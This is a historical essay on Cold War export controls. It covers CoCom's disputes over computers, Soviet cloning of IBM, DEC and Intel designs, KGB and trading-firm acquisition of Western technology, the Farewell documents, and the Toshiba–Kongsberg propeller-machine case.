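Computers also stayed on the list as products, because Bucy regarded them as a special case. His panel thought that even commercial use of computers trained programmers and gave the Soviets a "cultural" readiness for advanced technology. Bucy told the Senate in 1977 that Control Data would be "selling know-how" if it sold the Cyber 76. Daniels sees a tension between this position and the panel's view that exporting a piece of manufacturing equipment does not in itself reveal how to design the product. Bucy's point is convincing for programming but much less so for manufacturing, since a weather forecaster could use a Cyber 76 for years without learning how to make its circuits.

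America's allies had more practical objections. Several told Washington that their governments had no legal authority to control the sale of know-how, as opposed to equipment. Others thought it impossible to separate a technology from the product.

### Personal computers

The personal computer was the hardest case for this approach. If using computers prepared a society for advanced technology, then allowing the export of a cheap machine that millions of people could learn on was a serious concession. But personal computers were also the kind that governments were least able to keep from anyone.

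After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States urged its CoCom partners to tighten restrictions on personal computers, including models in common commercial use. The Defense Department was still defending such controls in the 1980s, when, according to *The Economist*, the machines "could be bought by anybody at a thousand different places". Personal computers were harder to control than supercomputers, which only one or two companies could make and whose buyers were all known to the maker, because anyone could buy a personal computer in a shop and carry it away in a suitcase without officials knowing.

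The Pentagon's position was defensible, since controls that had failed to keep personal computers out of the Soviet Union might still have kept them scarce there. But CoCom's members had written their rules for mainframes, and each year more desktop computers approached the limits.

The 1985 rules loosened controls on personal computers, at least on paper. When the reporter Mann asked William Archey, the acting assistant secretary of commerce, whether machines in the lowest band could now go to the East, Archey would not say yes. He said it depended on whether the computer had a hard disk, what was attached to it, and whether it was "ruggedized", meaning built to survive rough conditions. The accord also lifted controls on computers embedded in other equipment, but a colleague of Archey's feared that no existing product would qualify under one reading of "embedded".

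CoCom's members did not agree on a much shorter "core list" until 1991, the Soviet Union's last year. The list took effect that September and halved the number of controlled civilian technologies. Tech Monitor reported that Western companies would be able to sell the Soviets personal computers, minicomputers and workstations. Even Control Data's Cyber 960 no longer needed a licence.

### Why the allies cooperated, and where they stopped

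Argument A begins with the claim that CoCom denied the Soviet Union advanced computers. This required other countries that could supply them to cooperate with the United States, and for the most part they did. The United States and its close allies had nearly all the advanced technology, and they feared the Soviet Union and belonged to military alliances against it. Refusing to trade also cost them little, since the Warsaw Pact accounted for at most 10 percent of CoCom members' trade, according to Lind and Mastanduno.

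The allies still had more to lose than the Americans because trade with the East had always mattered more to Western Europe and Japan, as OTA notes in a companion chapter, *The East-West Trade Policies of America's CoCom Allies*. When OTA interviewed officials and businessmen in the late 1970s, the West German and French governments disagreed with Washington about goods with civilian uses, but nobody in either government questioned the embargo on weapons.

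West German officials saw exports as good for jobs and for relations with the East, and complained above all that American decisions were unpredictable. In July 1978, when Washington was using trade to protest against the treatment of Soviet dissidents, President Carter refused Sperry-Univac a licence to sell a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS. He changed his mind the following April, but the contract went to a French firm. French officials wanted to judge for themselves how to protect France, and suspected that countries blocked each other's sales until they had something similar to sell. The Japanese found CoCom useful as an excuse to turn down Chinese or Soviet requests for militarily sensitive goods without offending either neighbour.

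The United States considered more exports dangerous than its allies did, partly because its strategy relied on better technology to offset larger Soviet forces. American executives also believed that their French, German and Japanese competitors were evading the rules. OTA found the evidence for this mostly anecdotal, although the Toshiba and Kongsberg sales later provided a concrete example of evasion.

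The Europeans and Japanese generally answered "yes, but not much" when asked whether things would be different without CoCom. They would have kept their own controls on military technology, and the Soviet Union had few exports to pay for more imports. These respondents wanted fewer controls, so they had reason to play down CoCom's effect. Control Data's executives, who wanted to make sales, told Congress that the Soviets already needed 25 large computers a year.

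American re-export rules caused more resentment than the common lists did. Under American law, a French firm that had bought an American component needed the US government's permission to resell it. According to Galeev and Sastry, the United States was the only one of CoCom's 17 members with such rules. American officials thought the rules closed an obvious gap, since a customer in Paris could otherwise resell goods that American firms were banned from selling directly. The allies resented that a foreign government could veto or delay their exports, perhaps to help its own companies. In 1978 Japan used similar reasoning against the United States, which had asked CoCom to approve the sale of an IBM 370/138 to a factory in China. Japan objected that the main parts came from outside the United States and that IBM's Japanese subsidiary had assembled the machine. Gong reports that the Americans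 withdrew their request and that CoCom approved the sale after Japan submitted it instead.

A smaller dispute had already divided the allies in 1962, when Washington tried to stop them from selling the Soviet Union large steel pipe for an oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. Washington went through NATO because it knew Britain would refuse in CoCom. West Germany gave in and made its companies cancel their contracts, while Britain, Italy and Japan went on selling pipe. The embargo delayed the pipeline by about a year and led the Soviet Union to expand its own pipe production.

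The worst quarrel came 20 years later, over a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned American companies from supplying equipment for it. In June 1982 he extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies using American technology under licence. One of these was Britain's John Brown, which built turbines to General Electric designs and had a signed contract with Moscow. The British government had asked Washington in 1971 for a special licence so that the company could sell turbines to China.

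Reagan wanted to punish Moscow for the crackdown in Poland. His officials also feared that the pipeline would earn the Soviet Union hard currency and leave Western Europe dependent on its gas. The Europeans wanted the gas as an alternative to Middle Eastern oil, and they needed the work during a recession. They objected that Washington was overriding contracts already signed under European law, while American farmers kept selling grain to the Soviet Union. Even Margaret Thatcher, Reagan's closest ally, opposed the sanctions. Britain and France ordered companies to deliver, and Washington retaliated by cutting some of those companies off from American goods. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982, and the pipeline went ahead.

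CoCom survived the quarrel, and less than two years later its members agreed on the new computer limits, including a veto over exports of the fastest machines. The allies had never objected to keeping supercomputers from the Soviet military, but they refused to let the United States decide alone to restrict gas turbines as well, after the contracts had been signed.

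## Soviet copies of Western computers and chips

CoCom let the Soviet bloc import only a few large Western computers, so the bloc had to build nearly all of its large computers itself. From the late 1960s it built many of them as clones, meaning machines or chips that behave like a foreign original, usually so that they can run its software. Argument B's third premise is that an embargoed country will build substitutes, and the clones show how good those substitutes were.

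### The choice of IBM

Soviet engineers began with their own designs. In 1951 they finished the MESM, the first stored-program electronic computer in continental Europe, two years after the British EDSAC. But by the 1960s, according to Goodman's *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (1979), the industry was making many incompatible models in small numbers, mostly for scientific calculation. Customers wrote most of their own programs and did their own repairs. They also modified their machines, so two computers of the same model often could not run the same program.

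IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, was a family of compatible computers. A program that ran on a small model also ran on the larger ones, so a growing business could buy a bigger machine without rewriting its programs. IBM had built more than 35,000 of them by 1970. The Soviet Union began producing its own family of compatible computers, the Ural-10 series, at about the same time as IBM. The series was hard to program and badly suited to record-keeping, and Goodman doubts that the factories ever made more than 1,000.

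The Soviet plan for 1966 called for a new family of computers, later called the Unified System or Ryad ("series"). The project went first to the Moscow institute of Sergei Lebedev, who designed the BESM-6. Lebedev's colleagues were sceptical of the System/360 and of software compatibility in general, and did little. In January 1967 a commission decided that Ryad should reproduce a foreign design exactly, so that foreign programs would run on it. The next month officials offered the job to another Moscow engineer, V. K. Levin, whose recollections appear in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*.

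The Soviet government then had to choose whose design to copy. Britain's ICL and Germany's Siemens made computers much like IBM's and asked less for a licence, but the government never provided the foreign currency. The American embargo closed the Soviet market to IBM, but IBM's design was the easiest to copy without a licence, because the company had to supply manuals to customers worldwide and Soviet bookshops sold translations of some of them. Levin dates the final choice of IBM to the end of 1969. That choice may have been likely long before then, since Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, reports that a senior Soviet scientist had leaked a plan to follow IBM about five years earlier.

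The Soviet Union copied IBM's System/360 for its software. IBM and its customers had spent billions of dollars and tens of thousands of person-years writing programs for it, and Goodman saw no effective way to keep those programs from the Soviet bloc. Levin writes that nobody in the Soviet Union was seriously trying to create equivalent software.

Some people objected that copying IBM was degrading, according to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973). Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Bulgaria had licences for Western-style computers that were incompatible with Ryad, and they joined the project reluctantly. In *How IBM Won* (2025), Bodrova and Kalinov use newly declassified archives to argue that the authorities ignored alternatives proposed by leading Soviet scientists. Bashir Rameev, who had designed the Ural family of computers, later told the historian Boris Malinovsky about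 sharp conflicts in 1969 over which foreign design to copy. Levin, whose side had won, dismisses these as personal quarrels within a small circle, arguing that the foreign designs were all very similar.

### Architecture, circuits and production

Engineers can copy a computer at different levels. Copying the architecture means building a machine that executes the same instructions and stores data in the same format, which is enough to run the original's software. Copying a circuit means reproducing the arrangement of its transistors. Copying a production process means making the parts with equally pure materials and equally precise tools, so that the same share of them work.

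The Soviet bloc largely succeeded in copying IBM's architecture. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) reports that one East German model, the ES-1040, ran an unmodified IBM operating system. Soviet versions of IBM's operating systems kept the English commands, so some operators had to work with a dictionary. The copies were not fully compatible with IBM software, and Hungarian programmers failed to get an IBM program to run on the Soviet ES-1020.

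Even this success took a long time. IBM's microprograms, the lowest layer of software, controlled how the circuits carried out each instruction. They depended on the speed of IBM's circuits and were practically useless on Soviet hardware, so Soviet engineers had to write their own. Western experts judged that the Soviet bloc spent about as long adapting IBM's operating systems as IBM had spent writing them.

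Soviet circuits were also near copies of American ones. Many Ryad computers used chips of the 155 series, which matched the 7400 series from Texas Instruments pin for pin. The first Soviet circuit diagrams were identical to the American ones, but later versions had an extra transistor. A transistor that is driven too hard becomes slow to switch off, and American manufacturers dealt with this by adding gold to a precise part of the chip. Soviet designers probably added the transistor because their factories could not place the gold so precisely. The CIA inferred from this workaround that Soviet chip production was five to seven years behind.

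The Soviets had much less success with production, even when they bought the whole process. In December 1976 a Japanese company handed over a complete factory in Yerevan for plated-wire memory, which stores data in a magnetic film on fine wires. The company also supplied enough documentation to build copies of the factory. The plant could supposedly make 120 million bits of memory a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than 8 million. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) reports that the problem was the poor quality of Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment. The technology was also out of date, since the Japanese company stopped making plated-wire memory the same year it delivered the factory.

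In *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers*, Davis and Goodman (1978) called Ryad "effectively a reverse engineering" of the System/360. A year later Goodman preferred the term "functional duplication", because nobody had ever copied a major computer system so closely that its parts were interchangeable with the original's.

The embargo could withhold some kinds of knowledge much more easily than others. The CIA estimated that a team of Soviet engineers needed one to four years to work out how to copy a microprocessor, whereas a novice with one copy of a program could make more immediately. CoCom had little chance of protecting an architecture that IBM described in its manuals, but a better chance of withholding production know-how, as Bucy had recommended.

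### From original to clone

Intel introduced the 8080 microprocessor in 1974, and the CIA estimated that the Soviet equivalent, the K580, appeared in 1978. It ran programs written for the 8080. Enthusiasts photographed the inside of one for ZeptoBars' *KR580IK80A* (2012) and found that its wiring and connection points were in different places from the 8080's, although it had long been thought an exact copy. ZeptoBars' *Reverse-engineering of KR580VM80A / i8080 is complete!* (2015) reports that an engineer then reconstructed the whole circuit of 4,758 transistors and found no instruction that differed from Intel's. These findings fit the CIA's view that Soviet engineers adapted American designs to what their own factories could make.

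Some American companies tried to make copying harder. Zilog laid out parts of its Z80 processor to mislead anyone who studied them under a microscope, so a circuit that seemed to have three inputs had only two. These traps reportedly delayed a compatible chip from Japan's NEC by about six months. Soviet engineers found the traps by probing the working chip, according to CPU Shack (2021), a website on the history of processors.

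More complex chips were harder to copy. Soviet factories often split a processor across several simpler chips, even with circuit types for which Western companies considered this inefficient. The CIA thought they did so because they had trouble making large single chips. CPU Shack's *The Story of the Soviet 8080 Processor* (2021) says that Soviet industry could not match Intel's later 80286 and 80386.

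Development of the ES-1060, meant to be the most powerful computer in the first Ryad series, went much worse than that of the K580. Soviet planners wanted it for top-level economic planning and for work such as weather forecasting. They specified 2 million operations a second, comparable to the largest System/360 models of the mid-1960s, and hoped to start producing the Ryad series in 1970. In 1973 the ES-1060 was still being designed, and the fast chips it needed were only in experimental production. These chips ran hot, and the computer's design did not remove the heat well enough. The planners eventually moved the ES-1060 into the second series, Ryad-2, which followed IBM's later System/370. The CIA puts its first delivery in 1978, at about 1 million operations a second, and warns that even its figures for Ryad-2 machines were probably too optimistic.

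The SM-4, a smaller machine, did better. It was a clone of the PDP-11, a popular minicomputer from the American company Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), and ran DEC's software unmodified. It appeared four or five years after the models it copied, and its developers won a state prize in 1981. But its factories also had trouble, and in 1979 a Soviet official admitted to problems with yield and reliability.

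### How far behind the clones were

The CIA's 1985 report compared when American and Soviet producers first delivered equivalent civilian products. The table gives its estimates, based on information available in November 1984.

| Product | Soviet lag by first delivery | Allowing for quantity and quality |
|---|---|---|
| Memory chips | 3–5 years | Several years more |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 years | Several years more |
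| Minicomputers | 4–6 years | Several years more |
| Mainframes | 7–8 years | About 4 years more |
| High-performance disks | About 10 years | Not estimated separately |
| Supercomputers | At least 9 years | No Soviet equivalent yet |

The supercomputer figure counts from the first delivery of the American Cray-1 in 1976. The CIA expected no Soviet equivalent before 1985.

First delivery is a sensible measure for clones, because it is clear which original each one copies, but it is harder to apply to Soviet designs with no close American counterpart. The CIA also relied on civilian machines, although it believed they were a good guide to military ones. Its estimate for microprocessors matches the Defense Department's for microelectronics, but the two agencies may well have relied on some of the same intelligence.

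The gap in volume was far larger than the lag in years suggests. A market research firm estimated that companies outside the communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983. The CIA suspected, from fragmentary information, that Soviet output was two to three orders of magnitude lower, or roughly 60,000 to 600,000. DEC had almost 100,000 PDP-11s installed worldwide by the end of 1981. Soviet officials hoped to make 1,000 SM minicomputers a year by 1982, and a more optimistic forecast put production of the SM-4 alone at 1,500 in 1981. Even at 1,500 a year, the Soviet Union would have needed over 60 years to make as many machines as DEC had sold in about ten.

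Mainframes were also scarce. A senior Soviet planner had suggested that 12,000 to 15,000 Ryad computers would be available during the 1971–75 plan, but the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977) estimates that the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe built 1,701. The machines delivered were slower than planned and typically had a quarter of the planned memory. In 1973 one Ryad model, the ES-1030, cost about $1.2 million at the official exchange rate, roughly five times as much as the IBM model it resembled.

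Low volume also slowed technical progress. A factory that makes millions of chips soon learns which steps ruin the most chips and can fix those steps. Soviet factories made too few to learn as quickly. The CIA thought that the Soviet Union still had enough computers for high-priority military and civilian projects, but that everyone else had to wait.

### Why copying preserves a lag

Soviet planners deliberately waited for American designs to prove themselves before copying them. This reduced the risk of backing a failure, but it also guaranteed a delay. Suppose an American company first delivers a computer in year T. Soviet engineers need *a* years to see that it is a success and obtain an example with its manuals, *r* years to work out a version that their own industry can build, and *p* years to get a factory producing it. The clone then appears in year T + a + r + p, so:

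lag = a + r + p

The date of the original, T, drops out. If each American generation takes equally long to copy, each Soviet clone will be equally late. If performance also keeps doubling at the same rate, the American machines will keep the same performance advantage.

The first Ryad computers arrived about seven years after the IBM System/360 they copied, and the Ryad-2 machines arrived seven to eight years after the System/370. Soviet industry learned a great deal between the two generations, but IBM did too, so the gap did not narrow.

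A copier can reduce the lag by speeding up any of these steps. More engineers might shorten *r*, and a spy who obtained the plans before the product went on sale would shorten *a*. A country that starts 15 years behind can gain a lot by learning to copy in seven. But it can't overtake the leader by copying, because it would have to make something the leader hasn't yet made.

Each generation tends to be harder to copy than the last, so the lag is more likely to grow. The SM-4 was four or five years behind the machines it copied. DEC's next line, the VAX, came out in 1978, and the CIA expected the first Soviet equivalent by the end of 1985, about seven years later. The agency thought Soviet engineers would copy a later, simpler VAX, because its processor needed only four circuit boards, compared with 23 for the original.

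Staying compatible with IBM also made Soviet designers depend on its future decisions. In 1980 the CIA forecast that the lag in mainframes, about seven years in the mid-1970s, would grow, and that in the late 1980s the Soviet bloc would be using computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s. The 1985 report found that the lag between first deliveries had changed little so far, but forecast that the American lead would grow by one to three years by 1986.

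### Would Soviet designs have done better?

According to Unearned Wisdom's summary of *Chip War*, Miller argues that Soviet leaders failed to see that copying old designs "condemned them to backwardness" in an industry whose chips doubled in power every two years. An essay posted by Free Market Alternative (2022) describes how Boris Malin, a Soviet exchange student, brought a Texas Instruments chip home from Pennsylvania in his luggage. The official in charge of Soviet microelectronics ordered him to copy it "one-for-one, without any deviations". Soviet factories had chipmaking tools that measured in inches to make copying easier.

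Miller is right that the Soviet Union could not catch up while it waited for American products to copy. But his word "condemned" suggests that it would have done better with its own designs, and the evidence for that is weak.

Japan's experience counts against Miller's argument, because Japanese companies copied IBM's architecture and still made excellent chips. Goodman points out that the American company RCA was the first to copy it and that Japanese companies were the most successful at doing so. By 1984, Japanese and American factories were producing 256-kilobit memory chips, which the CIA did not expect Soviet factories to produce until late in the decade.

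The Soviet Union's own designs were often good, but they did not keep up either. The BESM-6 went into production in 1965, and until 1973 its processor was at least ten times as powerful as that of any other Soviet computer in serial production. But the American CDC 6600, released a year or two earlier, was much faster. The BESM-6 also had a small, slow memory and unreliable peripherals. Soviet factories were still making it in 1977, long after several American computers had far surpassed it. The Ural-10 series was perhaps four or five years behind its closest American counterpart when it appeared. This lag was shorter than Ryad's and is the best evidence for Soviet designs, but customers found the Ural much less useful.

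The Elbrus-1, a later machine from Lebedev's old institute, was only partly a native design. Its structure resembled that of an American Burroughs computer first delivered in 1970, but its designers were more ambitious and planned for up to ten processors working together. According to a Soviet brochure, the full version would perform 12 million operations a second and a single-processor version 1.5 million. Nearly all the machines that a source told the CIA about in 1982 had a single processor. Among the clones, the ES-1060 performed 1 million operations a second and the later ES-1065 3 million, by the CIA's figures. Counting operations is a crude way to compare such different computers, but the Elbrus-1 as delivered does not seem to have been much more powerful than the clones.

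The Elbrus-2, successor to the Elbrus-1, was supposed to exceed 100 million operations a second, but a Soviet scientist said in September 1983 that none had yet been produced. The CIA estimated that the Soviet Union built five to ten Elbrus computers a year, comparable to Cray's average of seven supercomputers, so volume was not the main problem at this level. But the Elbrus-1 depended on the same Soviet disk industry as Ryad, and the CIA thought slow disks were already holding the machine back.

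Soviet engineers could also design original chips. An American company that examined a Soviet K587 microprocessor in 1978 found evidence of native design ability. CPU Shack reports that Soviet manufacturers sometimes passed off their own chips as copies of Western ones to comply with the policy of copying, which suggests that the policy did waste some talent. But original designs still had to be made in Soviet factories, and Miller does not blame copying alone. SuperSummary's guide to *Chip War* also mentions the lack of sophisticated production processes and good materials, and in an article on Big Think Miller stresses the size of America's civilian market.

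### East Germany

East Germany copied more thoroughly than the Soviet Union and made better computers. Its engineers secretly acquired an IBM computer or its main parts, took them apart, and measured and analysed the pieces. According to the CIA's 1977 report, they needed at least 7,000 person-years to produce prototypes of the ES-1040. The ES-1040 was somewhat faster than its nearest counterpart, the IBM 360/50, and an American manufacturer that examined one reportedly found it highly reliable. However, it was not an exact replica. The CIA's 1980 report describes a circuit board of near-Western quality that did not seem to come from any Western design.

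East Germany's close contacts with West German companies contributed to this success, but its engineers still lagged behind IBM. IBM brought out the 360/50 in 1965, and the ES-1040 did not go into production until about 1974.

East German chips were good by the standards of the Soviet bloc. The ES-1055, delivered in 1979, was the first Ryad-2 computer with a main memory made of chips instead of magnetic cores, a change that IBM had made in 1971. The memory chips held 1,024 bits each and were hardly any faster than the cores they replaced. The CIA could not tell whether they were East German or imported, but thought East Germany could make them.

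In September 1988 the state company Carl Zeiss Jena presented the East German leader, Erich Honecker, with a sample of a one-megabit memory chip. American and Japanese companies had made prototypes by 1984. East Germany collapsed before its own version reached mass production.

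## How the Soviet Union obtained banned technology, and how it was caught

Much of what is public about how the Soviet Union obtained Western machines comes from *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*, a paper the Office of the Secretary of Defense released in 1985. It describes two programmes that ran at the same time. In one, weapons designers ordered individual machines and documents, mostly through the intelligence services. In the other, trading firms diverted production equipment to Soviet factories in bulk.

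### Orders from weapons designers

The Military Industrial Commission, known by its Russian initials VPK, managed weapons designers' requests for foreign technology. It brought together the heads of the main defence industries and normally kept weapons projects on schedule. Design bureaus in 12 industries told the VPK which foreign items would help them. It combined their requests into a list, chose who should obtain each item, and paid from the Soviet Union's billion-dollar collection budget. It set aside more than $3.5 million for an American MK 46 torpedo and about $560,000 for research documents on missile defence.

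In the early 1980s, for example, the Soviet electronics ministry requested a memory tester made by Xincom, part of the American company Fairchild. Such a machine writes data to a memory chip and checks that the same data comes back, so a factory can discard bad chips and find out what is causing the defects. The ministry wanted samples and manuals to copy, as well as enough testers for its own production lines. The VPK gave the order to the KGB and the Ministry of Foreign Trade. The tester arrived, and Soviet engineers used its design to build their own version, reportedly saving several hundred person-years of work. The original could also help them copy Western chips.

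A state committee for science then monitored how the industries used their acquisitions. Each ministry reported how much it had saved, and the VPK sent the totals to the party leadership every year.

Directorate T collected technology for the KGB and posted nearly 300 of its roughly 1,000 officers abroad. (Lind and Mastanduno date the directorate to 1963, but American accounts of the KGB documents described below date it to 1970.) The officers abroad, known as Line X, usually posed as science attachés or trade officials. Soviet military intelligence, the GRU, had about 1,500 officers abroad, all of whom collected technology as part of their duties. The Office of the Secretary of Defense thought the GRU probably filled twice as many orders as the KGB for the ministry in charge of radars and large computers, and ten times as many for the communications equipment industry.

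East European services also did much of the collecting, partly because Westerners were less wary of them. The Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982), which reprints a CIA report, describes the case of William Bell, an American radar engineer who was short of money. A neighbour with whom he played sports was a Polish intelligence officer and a vice president of a Polish-owned machinery firm incorporated in Illinois and Delaware. Over three years, Bell sold him more than 20 classified reports on future American weapons for $110,000, which was a tiny sum for the VPK.

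But most of the documents required no spying. About 90 percent of the roughly 100,000 that the VPK's collectors gathered each year were unclassified. Soviet designers learned a great deal about the American space shuttle from papers by NASA and its contractors, and the VPK identified at least 35 scientific conferences worth attending.

### Production equipment through trading firms

A designer might need only one radar to study, but a chip factory needs dozens of furnaces. In one year in the early 1970s, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, Soviet buyers illegally obtained 30 crystal pullers, which grow the silicon, and 99 diffusion furnaces, which add the impurities that make transistors work. They also obtained ten mask aligners, which position the pattern for each layer of a chip. Over about a decade, the Soviet Union acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of chipmaking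 equipment, covering every stage from preparing the silicon to testing the finished chips. It also bought hundreds of tons of electronics-grade silicon legally, and when Western governments restricted those sales, it kept getting silicon through intermediaries.

The Ministry of Foreign Trade, whose staff included many intelligence officers, ran this business. It preferred to hire independent Western traders, who worked for a fee or a commission. A trader typically went to Moscow to agree on the goods and the price. He then set up front companies, ordered the equipment as if for an ordinary Western customer, and moved it through several countries until its paperwork no longer showed that it was bound for the Eastern bloc. The Soviets paid by letter of credit and took no part in the ordering or shipping, so if customs officers seized the shipment, the trader was the one who went to prison.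 American officials identified over 300 firms in more than 30 countries that took part in such diversions.

A buyer could also import a computer legally and then use it for military work, which the CIA called an "in-place diversion". The engineers and inspectors at Serpukhov were there to prevent this.

### What the figures can show

The Pentagon published its acquisition figures to persuade the public that the leakage was enormous, and at first sight they do.

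| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Over 3,500 a year | Orders the VPK issued in the early 1980s |
| About one-third | Share of orders that collectors filled, at least partly, in a given year |
| 6,000 to 10,000 a year | Pieces of hardware acquired for the VPK, about half of which went into military research |
| About 100,000 a year | Documents acquired for the VPK, about a fifth of which went into military research |
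| Over 2,500 in about ten years | Major pieces of chipmaking equipment, some of it not under export control |

Most of these numbers came from the Soviet industries that had requested the goods. They reported how useful the goods were, and they had good reason to justify the expense. The Pentagon, which wanted tighter controls, then chose what to publish. It acknowledged that Soviet managers tended to inflate their savings but still considered the totals conservative because they left out capital costs.

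The weakest figure is the number of research projects that "benefited", over 5,000 a year. That was virtually every Soviet military research project, so you can't tell from the count which projects Western technology transformed and which had engineers who read a useful conference paper. Some individual claims are more impressive, such as Soviet officials' estimate that documents on the American F-18 fighter had saved them five years in developing a radar. But the Office of the Secretary of Defense also found that the Soviet Union still took about as long as before to field advanced weapons. The acquisitions seem to have improved the weapons and freed resources for other projects, without getting the weapons into service sooner.

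American intelligence knew much more about which technology the Soviets obtained than about how they used it. The CIA's *Summary Report on Technology Transfer to Communist Countries* (1981), written for the Senate intelligence committee, admits that evidence of Soviet use was limited and that direct military applications were "hard to confirm". The agency may have learned more afterward from a large collection of KGB documents, which France had offered it only three months before the report.

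There is also a puzzle about the success rate. The Pentagon took the fact that collectors filled only a third of the orders each year as a sign that Western security and export controls had some effect. But Weiss, in *The Farewell Dossier*, an account by a former White House official who read the KGB documents, says that Line X had met two-thirds to three-quarters of its requirements. Both could be right if unfilled orders stayed on the list. Suppose collectors fill a third of the outstanding orders each year. The share they have filled after n years is then

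1 − (2/3)^n

which is 33 percent after one year, 56 percent after two and 70 percent after three. In that case the controls mostly delayed acquisitions by a year or two. This is only a guess at how the figures fit together. They cover different collectors, and the hardest orders were presumably much less likely to be filled than the easy ones, however long they waited.

### The Farewell documents

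The KGB documents came from Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer who evaluated what Directorate T collected. *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024) reports that when Vetrov served in Paris, a contact in French counter-intelligence helped him hide an incident from Soviet officials. He later offered to work for the French, who codenamed him "Farewell". He photographed about 4,000 documents and handed them over. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about Vetrov at a summit in Ottawa in July 1981.

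The documents named more than 200 Line X officers, gave over 100 leads to people those officers had recruited, and listed what the KGB had obtained and what it still wanted. The CIA warned its allies, and Western governments expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet officers and their sources. Weiss writes that Line X's operations in Europe collapsed and that Soviet technology collection never recovered. By then Vetrov was in prison. He had killed a KGB colleague in early 1982, and the investigators discovered his spying. The Soviets executed him in 1983.

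Weiss probably overstates the damage to Soviet collection as a whole. The expulsions hurt Soviet spying, but traders working for a commission did not need KGB officers in embassies. Some of the most serious known diversions took place in 1983 and 1984.

The documents may also have allowed the CIA to sabotage what the Soviets stole. In January 1982 Weiss suggested to CIA director William Casey that the agency use the KGB's shopping list to supply goods that would look genuine but fail later. Weiss reasoned that the plan would work even if the Soviets found out, because they would start to distrust everything their spies brought home. By his account, doctored chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines on a gas pipeline, and defective plans in chemical plants and a tractor factory.

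The columnist William Safire told a far more dramatic version, carried by the Taipei Times (2004), in which the CIA's computer sabotage caused a huge explosion in Siberia. People tend to remember this version, but the evidence for it is poor. Weiss proposed the scheme and was keen to show that it had succeeded, yet he mentions neither software nor an explosion. Secrecy might explain the omission. But Safire had worked down the hall from Weiss in the Nixon administration and made him the hero of the story, so the two accounts may not be independent.

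Weiss's own version also calls for caution. He includes the Soviet space shuttle among the scheme's results, calling it a rejected NASA design, but the Pentagon traced Soviet knowledge of the shuttle to genuine, public NASA documents. He also writes that the Soviets never detected the operation, which makes its effects hard to check from their side. The CIA probably did pass on some doctored goods, but how much harm they did is unknown.

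### Customs officers and the VAX computers

Under Reagan, the US Customs Service began Operation Exodus to stop the traders. Agents at American ports looked for illegal exports of sensitive technology, concentrating on the riskiest goods and the companies that exported them (Wrubel, 1989, *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*). They passed suspicious shipments to specialists for inspection and used what they seized to trace the people behind the trade, some of whom worked for American companies.

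American officials had caught such shipments before. In the 1970s the Commerce Department discovered that a dummy company was buying an embargoed computer for Line X. Officials took the machine out of its shipping container and filled the container with sandbags. (They enclosed a note, which Weiss considers too rude to quote.)

The most famous seizure took place in Europe. Richard Mueller, a West German trader who at one time controlled more than 75 firms, had been supplying the Soviet Union since the early 1970s. In 1983 he bought several VAX computers, DEC machines that Soviet engineers were trying to copy and that were also useful for designing chips. His front companies shipped them from the United States to South Africa, then to West Germany and towards Sweden. West German and Swedish customs officers seized some of the equipment in late 1983 and early 1984, shortly before it would have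 reached the Soviet Union.

The seizure was the best-known success of customs enforcement, and the Pentagon celebrated it. But Stephen Bryen, who was in charge of the Pentagon's export control work, said that customs had recovered only seven of the fifteen containers. The rest got through, according to *Moscow's Technology Parasites* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1984). Mueller had been in the business for a decade, and between 1978 and 1983 he had already delivered computers and chipmaking equipment worth at least tens of millions of dollars.

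### Toshiba and Kongsberg

Mueller had to deceive the companies that made his computers. The Soviet Union could get more when manufacturers were willing to break the rules, as some in CoCom countries had done before. In 1976 the Cyril Bath Company, an American toolmaker, applied to sell the Soviets ten metal-forming presses. Washington refused because the presses could help the Soviet aircraft industry, then changed its mind on learning that France could supply similar ones. Investigators found that French firms had already exported such presses without asking CoCom. France never admitted to the sales, so the other members treated the presses as unavailable elsewhere and refused to approve the American sale. According to Wrubel, Washington usually overlooked its allies' evasions for fear of breaking up CoCom.

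The Toshiba–Kongsberg case involved a banned sale that was detected. In 1979 or early 1980 the Soviet trade organisation Tekmashimport asked Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow, to find a supplier of machines for cutting ships' propellers. Wako Koeki found Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba, which offered a machine called the MBP-110. *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken, 1988), a Norwegian defence study, says the machine stood two storeys high, weighed over 100 tonnes and could shape propellers up to 11 metres across. A computer moved it along nine axes at once, which let it cut complicated curves very precisely. CoCom's rules allowed members to export controllers for no more than two axes.

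The Soviets ordered four machines for $17.4 million, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case*. They insisted that the computer controllers come from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms company that had sold them controllers before. Kongsberg's share was about $2 million. Wako Koeki's trade with Vietnam had drawn export officials' attention, so C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading companies, handled the export instead. The parties signed five contracts in 1981, including one for five years of service and spare parts.

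Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg both lied to get their export licences. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a two-axis model, the TDP 70/110, to a civilian electricity project in Leningrad. No such model appeared in its brochures. Kongsberg described its nine-axis controllers as the two-axis version it was allowed to sell. Neither country's customs service was equipped to check whether a machine matched its papers, and both governments in practice trusted large companies to police themselves. A Japanese newspaper later reported that a trade ministry official had written Toshiba a memo on ways around the CoCom rules.

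The machines went to the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad in 1983 and the first half of 1984. Soviet engineers visited Japan four times to check them before delivery, and Japanese and Norwegian engineers made six trips to install them. Toshiba also delivered four smaller, five-axis propeller machines in 1984.

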